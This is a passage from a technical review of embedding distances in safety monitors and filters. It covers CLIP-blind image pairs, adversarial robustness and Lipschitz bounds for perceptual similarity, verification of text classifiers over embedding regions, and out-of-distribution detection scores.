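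The adjustment raised agreement with the LPIPS judgments but lowered agreement with THINGS, a collection of human judgments about objects from different categories.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for images that an encoder would get wrong, which DreamSim's test did not do. They embedded photographs from the ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics datasets with two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and picked out pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

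The reasoning is that if two images look clearly different but CLIP gives them almost the same embedding, CLIP must represent at least one of them badly. The team used DINOv2 to check automatically for visible differences, because it learned from images alone and tends to keep more visual detail. They then looked at the pairs to work out what CLIP had missed, and wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly.

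The differences fall into nine groups, including orientation, count, colour, position, and the state or condition of an object. To test other encoders, Tong and colleagues assembled 15 pairs of images for each group and wrote a caption for every image. An encoder gets a pair right only if it matches both images to their captions, so guessing separately for each image would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four CLIP-type encoders got right.

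| Difference between the images | CLIP | SigLIP | DFN | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Position relative to other things | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of all nine groups | 19.3 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

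EVA02 has about 12 times as many parameters as CLIP but got only 2 of the 15 orientation pairs right. Larger models and more training data helped mainly with state and colour. The improvement on state is mildly encouraging because many safety rules concern an object's state, such as whether a door is open.

Tong and colleagues searched for pairs that CLIP confuses, which partly explains its average. The scores of the other three are more informative, but they are coarse because a single pair changes a group's score by 6.7 points.

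The pairs don't show how often CLIP makes such mistakes. ImageNet alone has about 1.3 million images, which form more than 800 billion pairs, so a search can turn up 150 such pairs even if they are extremely rare. The frequency matters most for a monitor that watches ordinary scenes, but a planner or a policy in training may find even rare errors.

*Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the search for pairs with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55, and kept the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. The CLIP threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports that cosine similarities between images in CLIP generally run from 0.70 to 0.90. Two images with a similarity of 0.85 may therefore be no closer than an ordinary pair.

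The search also cannot show that DINOv2 is the better encoder in general, because it returns only pairs that DINOv2 separates. The reverse search would probably find pairs that CLIP separates and DINOv2 confuses. Neither search would find pairs that both encoders confuse.

### Retrained versions of CLIP

Several later projects have tried to fix this weakness in CLIP. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained it with feedback from an image generator and clearly beat both the original and an earlier method of the same kind. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) used pairs of images that differ by a specific edit, together with long captions, and also reports a substantial improvement. It measured averages of 18.5 and 20.0 percent for the original CLIP, depending on image resolution.

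*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP to bring the similarities between its image embeddings closer to DINOv2's, and found that this also helped. Wang, Li and colleagues combined such training with CLIP's original objective in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (October 2026). Averaged over repeated training runs, their version of the same CLIP model got 24.2 percent of the pairs right, or about 33 of 135, compared with 25 or 26 for the original. Guessing would achieve about the same score as their version. They say that fine-grained confusion remains a problem for CLIP, and acknowledge that the methods based on image generators do better on it.

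The test also favours methods that learn from DINOv2, because the original search selected pairs that DINOv2 could separate. A version of CLIP that copied DINOv2's distances would do well on these pairs even if it missed the same differences that DINOv2 misses. Pairs found without DINOv2 would be a fairer test.

### Similarity at several levels of abstraction

Besides fine details such as orientation and count, encoders also disagree with people about much broader similarities. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, measured this by asking people to pick the odd one out of three images. An encoder's odd one out is the image that remains after pairing the two with the most similar embeddings. Some sets contained three very different kinds of thing, some contained three images from one category, and others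 tested whether people and encoders could find the boundary between categories.

The table shows how often the encoders chose the same image as the majority of people, in percent. Guessing gives 33 percent.

| Level | Original encoders | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
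| Boundary between categories | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original encoders were good at telling categories apart, which many had been trained to do. They did much worse on the relations between distant categories, where the weakest encoder was hardly better than guessing. In one encoder, for example, images of lizards were close to images of plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. A rule that used a picture of one animal to keep a robot away from all animals would have failed with this encoder.

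Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the encoders in three steps:

1. They took a large vision model and fitted a linear transformation so that its distances matched human choices in the THINGS collection. This "teacher" agreed with people 61.7 percent of the time, when the most that the noise in the judgments allowed was 66.7 percent.
2. They used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into clusters, and to generate a very large number of artificial odd-one-out judgments.
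3. They trained the other encoders to reproduce these judgments, including how certain the teacher was.

After retraining, the lizards moved closer to other animals. At the broadest level, the encoders matched the majority more often than people matched one another, which is possible because a majority verdict smooths out individual differences. The encoders' uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the time people took to answer. At the broadest level, the correlation rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. A monitor could use this uncertainty to identify scenes that a person should review. Retraining also improved the classification of images from a single example in 32 of 40 tests, so closer agreement with people did not make the encoders less useful.

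General progress in AI has not made retraining unnecessary so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's 2025 multimodal language model, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original encoders on this test, but did clearly worse than the retrained ones.

Retraining tended to move images of the same basic category closer together and images of unrelated categories further apart. This helps a safety rule about animals, but it might harm a rule that separates cracked gas bottles from intact ones, since both belong to the same category. Agreement with human judgment on sets within one category improved for most encoders, but the test did not include the kinds of differences a safety rule would depend on.

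### When overall similarity is right and the rule still fails

Even perfect agreement with people would not make a distance suitable for a safety rule, because the people in these studies judged which image was more similar overall, while a safety rule concerns one particular aspect of an image.

Suppose an embedding has 100 coordinates, each equal to 0.1 or −0.1, so that its length is 1. One coordinate shows whether the stove is on, and the others describe the rest of the kitchen. The target picture shows a kitchen with the stove on. A picture of the same kitchen with the stove off differs in one coordinate, so its cosine similarity to the target is 0.98. A picture of a different kitchen with the stove on differs in 20 coordinates, so its similarity is 0.6. Nearly everyone would also judge the same kitchen with the stove off to be more similar to the target. But if an alarm's similarity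 threshold is low enough to detect that the stove is on in the different kitchen, the alarm will also go off for the same kitchen with the stove off.

In this example, the embedding contains the detail, but the distance gives it too little weight. Learned weights like those in LPIPS could correct this. The squared L2 distance is 0.04 for the cold stove and 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 for the other kitchen. Multiplying the stove coordinate by 5 raises the first distance to 25 × 0.04 = 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the picture with the lit stove is now nearer to the target. Training would find such a weight only if people had judged the pictures by the stove. The failure projector in AnySafe works on the same principle, with labels that compare only positions.

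If the encoder has discarded the detail, no choice of weights can recover it. It is harder to tell whether CLIP discards such details or only gives them too little weight. A high cosine similarity alone does not prove that the information is gone, since a classifier can sometimes detect a small difference between two embeddings. But in the test by Tong and colleagues, CLIP failed to match images to captions that stated the difference explicitly. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, vision-language models trained to use CLIP's image features, also tended to fail on the same kinds of difference, so for some details the information is at least difficult to recover. And when the image itself lacks the information, as with a gripper that looks the same before and after release, even a perfect encoder would fail.

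An engineer can test whether an image distance suits a rule by measuring it on pairs of pictures that differ only in the detail the rule names, such as the same kitchen with the stove on and off. If the distances within these pairs are smaller than the distances between different kitchens, the raw distance is unsuitable for the rule, even if it scores well on DreamSim's test.

### Small changes that move an embedding far

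Deliberately altered images can do much more damage than the ordinary ones discussed so far. Changes too small for a person to notice can move an image's embedding far from where it was, which can hide a fire from a monitor that uses an avoidance rule. Such changes can also bring the embedding close to that of an unlike image, and under a goal rule this can make the robot report that it has arrived when it hasn't.

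In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) measured how badly this affects DreamSim. They express the size of a change as the L2 norm of all the pixel changes. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of size 2 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.005, or 1.3 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the percentage of DreamSim's test sets on which each distance still agreed with people after an attack on the reference image.

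| Size of the change | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 |

When the change was of size 2, DreamSim was wrong almost every time. In a second test, with 500 photographs, a change of size 1 produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 between an image and its altered copy. DreamSim distances are normally about that large between pictures of different things, but a person would have seen no difference between the image and its copy.

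### What a provable bound promises

LipSim is the distance that Ghazanfari and colleagues built to resist such attacks. They trained a new encoder to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, but constructed every layer so that it can never enlarge a difference between two inputs. If f is the encoder and δ a change to the image x, then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz. The encoder's last step brings every embedding to length 1. (This step keeps the property only if the embedding was at least that long beforehand. Otherwise the system declines to give a guarantee, which never happened on the test images.) For a target picture t and cosine distance d, it follows that

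|d(x + δ, t) − d(x, t)| = |(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(t)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The first inequality holds because f(t) has length 1. A change to the image therefore can't alter its distance to the target by more than the size of the change. For example, if a fire rule has a threshold of 0.3 and the current frame is at distance 0.2 from the target, no change smaller than 0.1 can hide the fire, whatever attack produces it.

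The same argument gives a guarantee for comparisons. If the reference is closer to image A than to image B by a margin M, no change to the reference smaller than M / ‖f(A) − f(B)‖ can reverse the order. For example, with a margin of 0.05 and embeddings 0.25 apart, a change must be at least 0.2 to reverse the order.

In exchange for the guarantee, LipSim agrees with people less often. Without any attack, it disagreed with them on 14.4 percent of the test sets, compared with only 3.8 percent for DreamSim. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. For the same version of LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove a correct answer on 62.9 percent of the sets for changes of size 0.14, 35.4 percent for size 0.28, and 11.2 percent for size 0.42. A version trained for larger margins reached 23.5 percent at size 0.42 but agreed with people slightly less often when there was no attack.

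These figures are much lower than LipSim's accuracy under attack. After an attack of size 0.5, LipSim was still right on 82.9 percent of the sets, but the proof can cover at most 11.2 percent at that size. LipSim's true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between the two numbers. A stronger attack might do much more damage, or the proof might be too cautious.

The bound also covers few of the changes that a robot encounters every day. Raising every value in a 224-by-224 image by 0.01, a barely visible increase in brightness, is a change of size 3.9. Two cosine distances cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound gives no information about such a change. It is also uninformative when the camera turns slightly or a cloud passes over the sun. An engineer who expects these changes still has to collect images with different lighting and camera angles and check the distances on them.

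Most importantly, the bound makes a distance stable but does not make it right. Like the conformal guarantee for monitors, it can hold even for a useless distance. If LipSim places a harmless fire in a grate close to a burning warehouse, it will still place them close together after small changes to the images.

Stability can make the rule miss small details. Suppose a distant warning light takes up four pixels, and switching it on changes one colour value in each by 0.2. The whole change has a size of 0.4, so the bound keeps the embeddings with the light on and off within 0.4 of each other, and their cosine similarity is at least 0.92. The bound applies equally to an attacker's alteration and to a real change of the same size in the scene. An engineer who needs the robot to detect the light should add a separate detector that can look at those four pixels alone.

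## Verifying text classifiers over regions of embedding space

LipSim's guarantee covers small changes to an image's pixels. Text has no such small changes, because replacing a single word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. A useful guarantee for text would cover every sentence that means the same as a given one. Nobody can list all those sentences, so researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of tests, draw a region around the given sentence's embedding. They try to prove that a classifier gives the same answer at every point in the region.

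Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied how well such proofs carry over to real sentences, using two safety datasets. One has 6,800 questions put to a chatbot. Half of them ask in some way whether it is a robot, which some laws require a chatbot to disclose. The other has 2,917 questions, about half of which are medical questions that a chatbot may have to decline. A sentence encoder embeds each question, and a small classifier flags those that need a controlled answer. In ordinary tests, the classifier labeled about 94 percent of the questions correctly on both datasets.

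### How a proof covers infinitely many points

The simplest classifier computes a score g(z) = w · z + b from an embedding z and flags the sentence if the score is positive. Over an L2 ball with centre c and radius r, the lowest score is

g(c) − r‖w‖

because the score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w. Over a box in which each coordinate zᵢ runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, every coordinate can take its worst value separately, so the lowest score is

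b + Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If the lowest score is positive, the classifier flags every point in the region.

The classifier in the study has a hidden layer, so the proof needs special software. ERAN computes bounds on the output of each layer, which is fast but can be too imprecise to prove a true statement. Marabou is slower, but it examines the two cases of each ReLU separately and can in principle prove or disprove every statement. For one classifier and one set of medical regions, ERAN verified 57 percent of the regions, Marabou 82 percent and a third program, αβ-CROWN, 88 percent. The classifier may therefore handle a region correctly even if a program fails to verify it.

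The proofs do not cover the encoder. According to Casadio and colleagues, αβ-CROWN can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the basic version of BERT has about 110 million.

### The embedding gap

A proof about a region covers all the vectors in it, most of which are not the embedding of any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. If a region contains no sentence except the one at its centre, the proof is correct but useless. A region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the one at its centre.

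For example, one question in the robot dataset is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of the language model Vicuna's rephrasings was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the rephrasing's embedding lies in the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will flag it anyway.

### A ball and a rotated box in two dimensions

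Suppose a classifier has to flag messages that report chest pain, and an encoder produces these invented embeddings:

| Message | Embedding (x, y) | L2 distance from the first message | Rotated coordinates (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have chest pain" | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| "My chest hurts" | (3.7, 3.4) | 5.02 | (5, 0.5) |
| "There is a pain in my chest" | (−4.3, −2.6) | 5.02 | (−5, 0.5) |
| "I have no chest pain" | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0, 2) |

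A ball centered on the first message needs a radius of at least 5.02 to contain both paraphrases, so it also contains the negated message, which is at distance 2. An axis-aligned box around the first three messages runs from −4.3 to 3.7 in x and from −2.6 to 3.4 in y, and it contains the negated message too.

The paraphrases vary mostly along one diagonal. The last column uses new axes, with u = 0.8x + 0.6y along that diagonal and v = −0.6x + 0.8y perpendicular to it. Casadio and colleagues find such axes with the singular value decomposition of the embeddings they want to enclose. In the new coordinates, the box around the first three messages runs from −5 to 5 in u but only from 0 to 0.5 in v. The negated message has a v of 2, so it is outside the box.

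A classifier with the score 1 − v is right about all four messages. A second classifier, with the score 10 − v, wrongly flags the negated message with a score of 8. Over the ball, their lowest scores are −4.02 and 4.98, so only the second classifier passes. No classifier that classifies the negated message correctly could pass, because that message is in the ball. Over the rotated box, the lowest scores are 0.5 and 9.5, so both classifiers pass.

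The rotated box works here only because the negation moves the embedding in a direction in which the paraphrases hardly vary. Another paraphrase at (0, −1) in the rotated coordinates would be outside the box, so the proof would not cover it.

### Why negation and numbers are hard for encoders

Encoders often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent. Eight of nine encoders put the negation closer, and the ninth gave a tie. With one encoder, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for the negation and 0.82 for the paraphrase. For embeddings of length 1, these correspond to L2 distances of about 0.35 and 0.6, so any ball centered on the original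 sentence that contains the paraphrase also contains the negation.

Cao then tested the encoders on a large collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For the highest-rated pairs, the encoders put a sentence closer to its partner than to its negation 77 percent of the time. For pairs rated one step lower, they put the negation closer slightly more than half the time.

Encoders can give a statement and its denial similar embeddings because they infer the meaning of a word or sentence from the words around it, and the two appear in similar contexts. This helps search engines, since a person looking for pages about chest pain may also want pages that rule it out. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPNet, a widely used sentence encoder, gives "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming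 is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

NevIR tests search models on pairs of queries that differ in negation. MPNet ranked the documents correctly for both queries in only 8 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. An encoder that ignores negation scores below chance because it ranks the same document first for both queries, so it gets one of them wrong. Truong and colleagues trained MPNet further on 248,000 examples with negated and hedged sentences, which raised its NevIR score to 41 percent, while its average score on general search tasks fell from 43 to 36.

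Some evidence suggests that embeddings contain information about negation but that it has too little influence on the distance. In encoders for images and text, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts a text embedding by about 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction for different concepts. If sentence encoders behave the same way, a region shaped by paraphrases could exclude negations, as the rotated box did. However, *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) reports that trying to correct the embedding itself by removing the negated concept only dilutes that concept, and argues that a single embedding cannot express that something must be absent.

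Embeddings also lose numerical details. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 text encoders could distinguish texts containing different numbers. Their average accuracy was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. According to the paper, this is probably because training rewards similarity between whole sentences or paragraphs rather than accuracy on such details. In *TabEmbed* (2026), the similarity that Qwen3-Embedding gave between a condition such as "Revenue greater than 500" and a series of values often had almost no correlation with whether the values met the condition.

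How much this matters depends on what the classifier has to separate. A filter for medical questions can safely treat "Can I take 2 of these tablets?" and "Can I take 20 of these tablets?" alike, but a filter that detects overdoses has to tell them apart.

### What the proved regions contain

Casadio and colleagues automatically generated variants of each sentence to find out how many paraphrases a region captures. They introduced typing errors; deleted, repeated or reordered words; changed the tense; or had a language model called Polyjuice rewrite the sentence. They counted negation as harmless for the robot questions, since a user who asks the chatbot whether it is *not* a robot should still get a truthful answer. They say they left negation out for the medical questions because "no pain when straightening knee" may no longer be a request for help.

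They compared three kinds of region, all in a 30-dimensional space. The first is a cube centered on each sentence. The second is a single box around a whole class, shrunk until it contained no sentence from the dataset's other class. The third is a box around a sentence and several of its variants, which were made by changing words in the robot questions and by rewriting the medical ones. "Proved" is the percentage of regions in which the software proved that the classifier always gives the right answer, and "captured" is the percentage of test variants that fall in some region.

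| Region | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: captured | Medical questions: proved | Medical questions: captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cube (±0.005) | 88.7 | 1.95 | 97.9 | 0.09 |
| Larger cube (±0.05) | 1.8 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 28.5 |
| One box around the class | 0 | 50.9 | 0 | 37.1 |
| Box around variants | 11.7 | 47.7 | 61.6 | 28.7 |

(The results for the small cubes and the class box come from ERAN, and the others from Marabou.)

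The share of proved regions can be misleading. For the medical questions, the software proved nearly all of the small cubes, but together the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 variants.

Casadio and colleagues call their cubes "balls" but did not test L2 balls. The table still puts limits on the results for L2 balls. An L2 ball with radius 0.05 fits inside the larger cube, so it captures at most 38.5 percent of the robot variants, and any proof for the cube also covers the ball. An L2 ball that contains the whole cube needs a radius of at least 0.05 × √30, or about 0.27. It captures at least as many variants as the cube and can't be easier to verify.

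The boxes around variants did better than the larger cubes. For the robot questions, the boxes and cubes had about the same volume, but the software proved a higher share of the boxes, and the boxes captured a higher share of variants. Part of the advantage in captured variants may be because the test included the same kinds of word changes that the team had used to build the boxes. For the medical questions, the boxes captured almost the same share of variants as the cubes. The software proved many more of the boxes even though their average volume was 200 times larger, so shape matters as well as size. The experiments do not show how much rotation contributes, because the team rotated every box and cube.

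The "captured" columns count variants that fall in any region, including unproved regions, where a variant has no guarantee. Casadio and colleagues call the 47.7 percent encouraging and describe it as a result for verified boxes, but Marabou had proved only 11.7 percent of the boxes.

Training the classifier to answer correctly at the worst point found in each region can raise the share of regions proved. With the best version of this training, Marabou proved 45 percent of the word-change boxes and 82 percent of the medical rewrite boxes. But a classifier that flagged every sentence would also pass all of these proofs, and the training pushes the classifier to flag everything near a robot question. In a later experiment with similar training, recall on the robot test questions rose from 91 to 99 percent, while precision fell from 96 to 85 percent. With a larger encoder, precision fell from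 97 to 60 percent.

### Sentences from the wrong class

In the later experiment, Casadio and colleagues also counted the sentences from the wrong class that fell inside proved regions. They built each region from about 16 variants of a sentence, including rewrites by Vicuna, and dropped any variant whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. The results below are for their best-performing encoder and classifier.

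| Dataset | Regions proved | Variants captured by proved regions | Proved regions with a wrong-class sentence | Wrong-class sentences captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 regions | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) |
| Medical questions | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 of 989 regions | 0 of 12,709 |

The team did not do this count for the cubes. They conclude that the problem exists but does not seem severe in practice, and that an engineer could remove the few affected regions. Some of the errors also come from doubtful labels, such as the one for "You a chump", a variant of a question that the dataset does not count as asking about robots.

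The count is less reassuring than it looks because it includes only variants of sentences from the other class. In the medical dataset, that class consists of questions on other subjects, which even an encoder that ignores negation and numbers can separate from medical ones. The count also omits rewrites that changed a robot question's meaning, because they keep the original's label. Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rewrites from the robot dataset and judged the label wrong for 20 and 24 percent, respectively. Vicuna supplied more than a quarter of the robot variants, so roughly 6 percent of all robot variants may have been in the wrong class before the team removed any.

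The captured shares, including the 70.6 percent, may also not apply to new paraphrases, because the team may have tested the regions on the same variants it used to build them. The paper uses the same notation for both sets. Across all encoders and classifiers in this experiment, the share of captured variants was within about three percentage points of the share of proved regions, as one would expect if the sets were the same.

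### From a proof to a safety claim

For a filter, as for a hazard monitor, a miss is worse than a false alarm. Casadio and colleagues therefore tolerate some wrong-class sentences in the regions, but the regions must capture nearly all medical questions. The priorities are reversed for a region of messages that the system may answer freely, where a single dangerous question is a serious failure.

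A proof that the classifier flags every point in a region adds something only for messages that nobody has seen yet, and only if an engineer knows which of those messages will land in the region. Once a message has arrived, the system can run the classifier on it. The team's proposal to combine the proved regions with the classifier in one filter would not catch any additional messages, because the classifier already flags every point in those regions.

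So the proof alone supports no claim about medical questions or disclosure. The authors largely accept this, writing that similarity of meaning is not effectively computable and so there is "no hope" of a perfect encoder. They respond by building regions from variants that keep the meaning, removing doubtful variants, and reporting the captured share and the wrong-class count next to the share of proofs.

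This is a sensible answer, but it changes the kind of guarantee. The share of captured paraphrases is estimated from a sample, like the thresholds in runtime monitoring, and the estimate applies only to messages that resemble the sample. The filter for doubtful variants also relies on the distances it is meant to check. In every encoder Cao tested, a sentence and its negation had a similarity between 0.6 and 1, so a cut-off of 0.6 would let nearly every negation through.

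Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tied the region to examples of harm instead. They drew rotated boxes around the internal vectors of known toxic texts in the last layer of three classifiers, where a formula directly gives the lowest score in a box. They could not verify any configuration of boxes, partly because the classifiers missed some of the texts inside, which makes a proof impossible for any box containing one of those texts. For the largest classifier, the boxes also left out most of the toxic texts held back for testing, although the classifier recognized all of them.

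An engineer who wants to rely on a proved region should test it on sentences that weren't used to build it. People could write new paraphrases and near misses, such as sentences with an added negation or a changed number, and count how many of each fall inside the region.

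## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance from the training data

Tests on new sentences, like calibration runs with a robot, provide evidence only about the kinds of input an engineer thought to collect. A common safeguard is out-of-distribution detection, a separate check that raises an alarm when an input's embedding lies far from the embeddings of the training data. The check measures distance to a whole dataset instead of to a picture of one failure, so the engineer doesn't have to imagine beforehand what might go wrong. Distance functions are also easier to compare in this setting, because researchers can run many of them on the same encoder and the same public image datasets.

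### Four scores

In most of these comparisons, the encoder is an image classifier without its last layer. Its training images belong to labeled classes, such as the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

The simplest score is the L2 distance from the new embedding to the nearest class mean, where a class mean is the average of the training embeddings in that class. This works well if each class forms a round cloud and the clouds are about equally wide.

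Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They estimated the covariance matrix by subtracting from each training embedding the mean of its class, then pooling the differences from all classes. This method allows the classes' clouds of embeddings to be stretched and tilted, but assumes they all have the same shape, because the classes share one matrix.

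Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did without class means:

1. Rescale the new embedding and all training embeddings to length 1.
2. Measure the L2 distance from the new embedding to every training embedding.
3. Sort these distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.

With k above 1, a single stray training image cannot make an unfamiliar input look familiar. The team used a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of the clouds, but it does require many training examples near every familiar scene. If a robot has seen a situation only 20 times and k is 50, that situation may be scored as unfamiliar.

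The last score is the highest cosine similarity to a class mean or a training example. Using it means assuming that only the direction of an embedding matters. For nearest neighbours it adds nothing, because Sun and colleagues already rescale every embedding to length 1 in their score.

The shape of the data can make these scores conflict. Suppose a camera turns in a full circle and the embeddings of its views form a ring with a radius of 1. Their mean is at the centre of the ring. A new embedding there has an L2 distance and a Mahalanobis distance of 0 from the mean, the most familiar score possible, but it is a distance of 1 from every training embedding before any rescaling.

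The threshold usually comes from familiar data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the neighbour score for each of n reference embeddings and sets the threshold to the n(1 − α)-th smallest score. With 10,000 embeddings and an α of 5 percent, this is the 9,500th smallest. This limits false alarms on familiar inputs. Unlike the conformal threshold for a named hazard, it cannot limit misses, because it uses no examples of what the alarm should detect.

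### Early comparisons

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar images pass, then measure what share of unfamiliar images also pass. This share is called the miss rate below. In the papers, it is called the false positive rate, because "positive" there means familiar. A detector that flagged images at random would have a miss rate of 95 percent.

In 2022, the neighbour score seemed clearly better than Mahalanobis distance. With a contrastive encoder trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured average miss rates of 38.5 percent for the neighbour score and 63.2 percent for Mahalanobis distance. They also found that the embeddings within each class failed a statistical test for the normal distribution that Mahalanobis distance assumes. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses nearest neighbours to find unfamiliar regions within an image and reports that L2 worked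 best of the distances tested.

However, the results varied widely between collections of unfamiliar images. With an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the neighbour score had an average miss rate of 29 percent, compared with 38 percent for Mahalanobis distance, but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections. It missed 9 percent of the pictures of house numbers, compared with 28 percent for the neighbour score, but 84 percent of the photographs of places, compared with 48 percent.

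### Mahalanobis++

A larger comparison, *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), reversed the order. It tested 44 ImageNet encoders on five collections of unfamiliar images. It also modified the Mahalanobis score by rescaling every embedding to length 1 before computing the class means and the covariance matrix. The table shows average miss rates in percent for some of the encoders.

| Encoder | Neighbour score | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
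|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg2" training | 47.5 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| Average of all 44 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

Rescaling lowered the average miss rate of Mahalanobis distance by 7.6 percentage points and helped with 41 of the 44 encoders. The rescaled version, Mahalanobis++, had a lower miss rate than the neighbour score with every encoder, and it had the best result of all 16 methods with 30 encoders. Müller and Hein report that it also did better than cosine similarity in every case they considered. Their main comparison does not include L2 distance to the class mean.

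Most of the five collections contain some images that belong to ImageNet classes, which makes every method look worse than it is. On NINCO, from which researchers had removed such images, rescaling lowered the average miss rate from 53.8 to 42.9 percent.

These rates are still high for a safety check. Even the best method lets through more than a third of unfamiliar images on average, while 5 percent of familiar ones cause a false alarm. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The misses are also concentrated where they are hardest to notice, in the two collections that most resemble ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ missed 53 percent of the images in those two, compared with about 23 percent in the other three.

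### Why length disturbs the covariance estimate

The shared covariance matrix is an average over all classes, so it fits badly if some classes vary much more than others. Suppose two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3 in some direction. The shared variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.24. An unfamiliar image lies 3 units from the mean of the narrow class, and an ordinary member of the wide class lies 6 units from its own mean. With a separate standard deviation for each class, the unfamiliar image is 3 standard deviations away and the familiar one is 2, so the unfamiliar image stands out. With the shared matrix, the distances are about 1.3 and 2.7, so the familiar image looks more unusual.

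Differences in embedding length can cause this problem. If embeddings in the first class have a length of about 10 and those in the second about 30, the same difference in angle moves an embedding three times as far sideways in the second class. Dividing each embedding by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the shared matrix fits both. The two images are then about 3 and 2 standard deviations away again.

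Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, longer embeddings received larger Mahalanobis distances whether or not the images were familiar. The model's embeddings have 1,024 coordinates, and with that many, normally distributed embeddings of one class would all have nearly the same length. The actual lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. The detector caught all the unfamiliar embeddings when the researchers doubled their lengths without changing their directions, but missed all of them when the lengths were halved. It also accepted a vector of zeros as familiar.

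The last result makes sense if the embeddings vary a lot in length. Embeddings of a class get longer or shorter along the line from the origin to the class mean, so their variance in that direction would be large. Mahalanobis distance would then give less weight to the gap between the class mean and the origin.

This matters in practice because very plain images tend to produce short embeddings. In a test with 17 kinds of artificial image, such as noise and single colours, Mahalanobis distance without rescaling missed more than a tenth of the images for 10 kinds with SwinV2 and for 14 kinds with an encoder based on CLIP. With rescaling, it missed no more than a tenth of any kind with either encoder. A robot that used the distance without rescaling might therefore treat black frames from a broken camera as familiar.

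The neighbour score needs rescaling even more. In one test by Sun and colleagues, rescaling cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from about 99.5 percent to 38.5 percent. In their data, familiar images had longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors tend to be far apart even when their directions are similar, so without rescaling a familiar image could seem far from the training data. Müller and Hein often found the reverse, with longer embeddings for unfamiliar photographs, so length is not a reliable sign of familiarity.

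### Predicting which distance will work best

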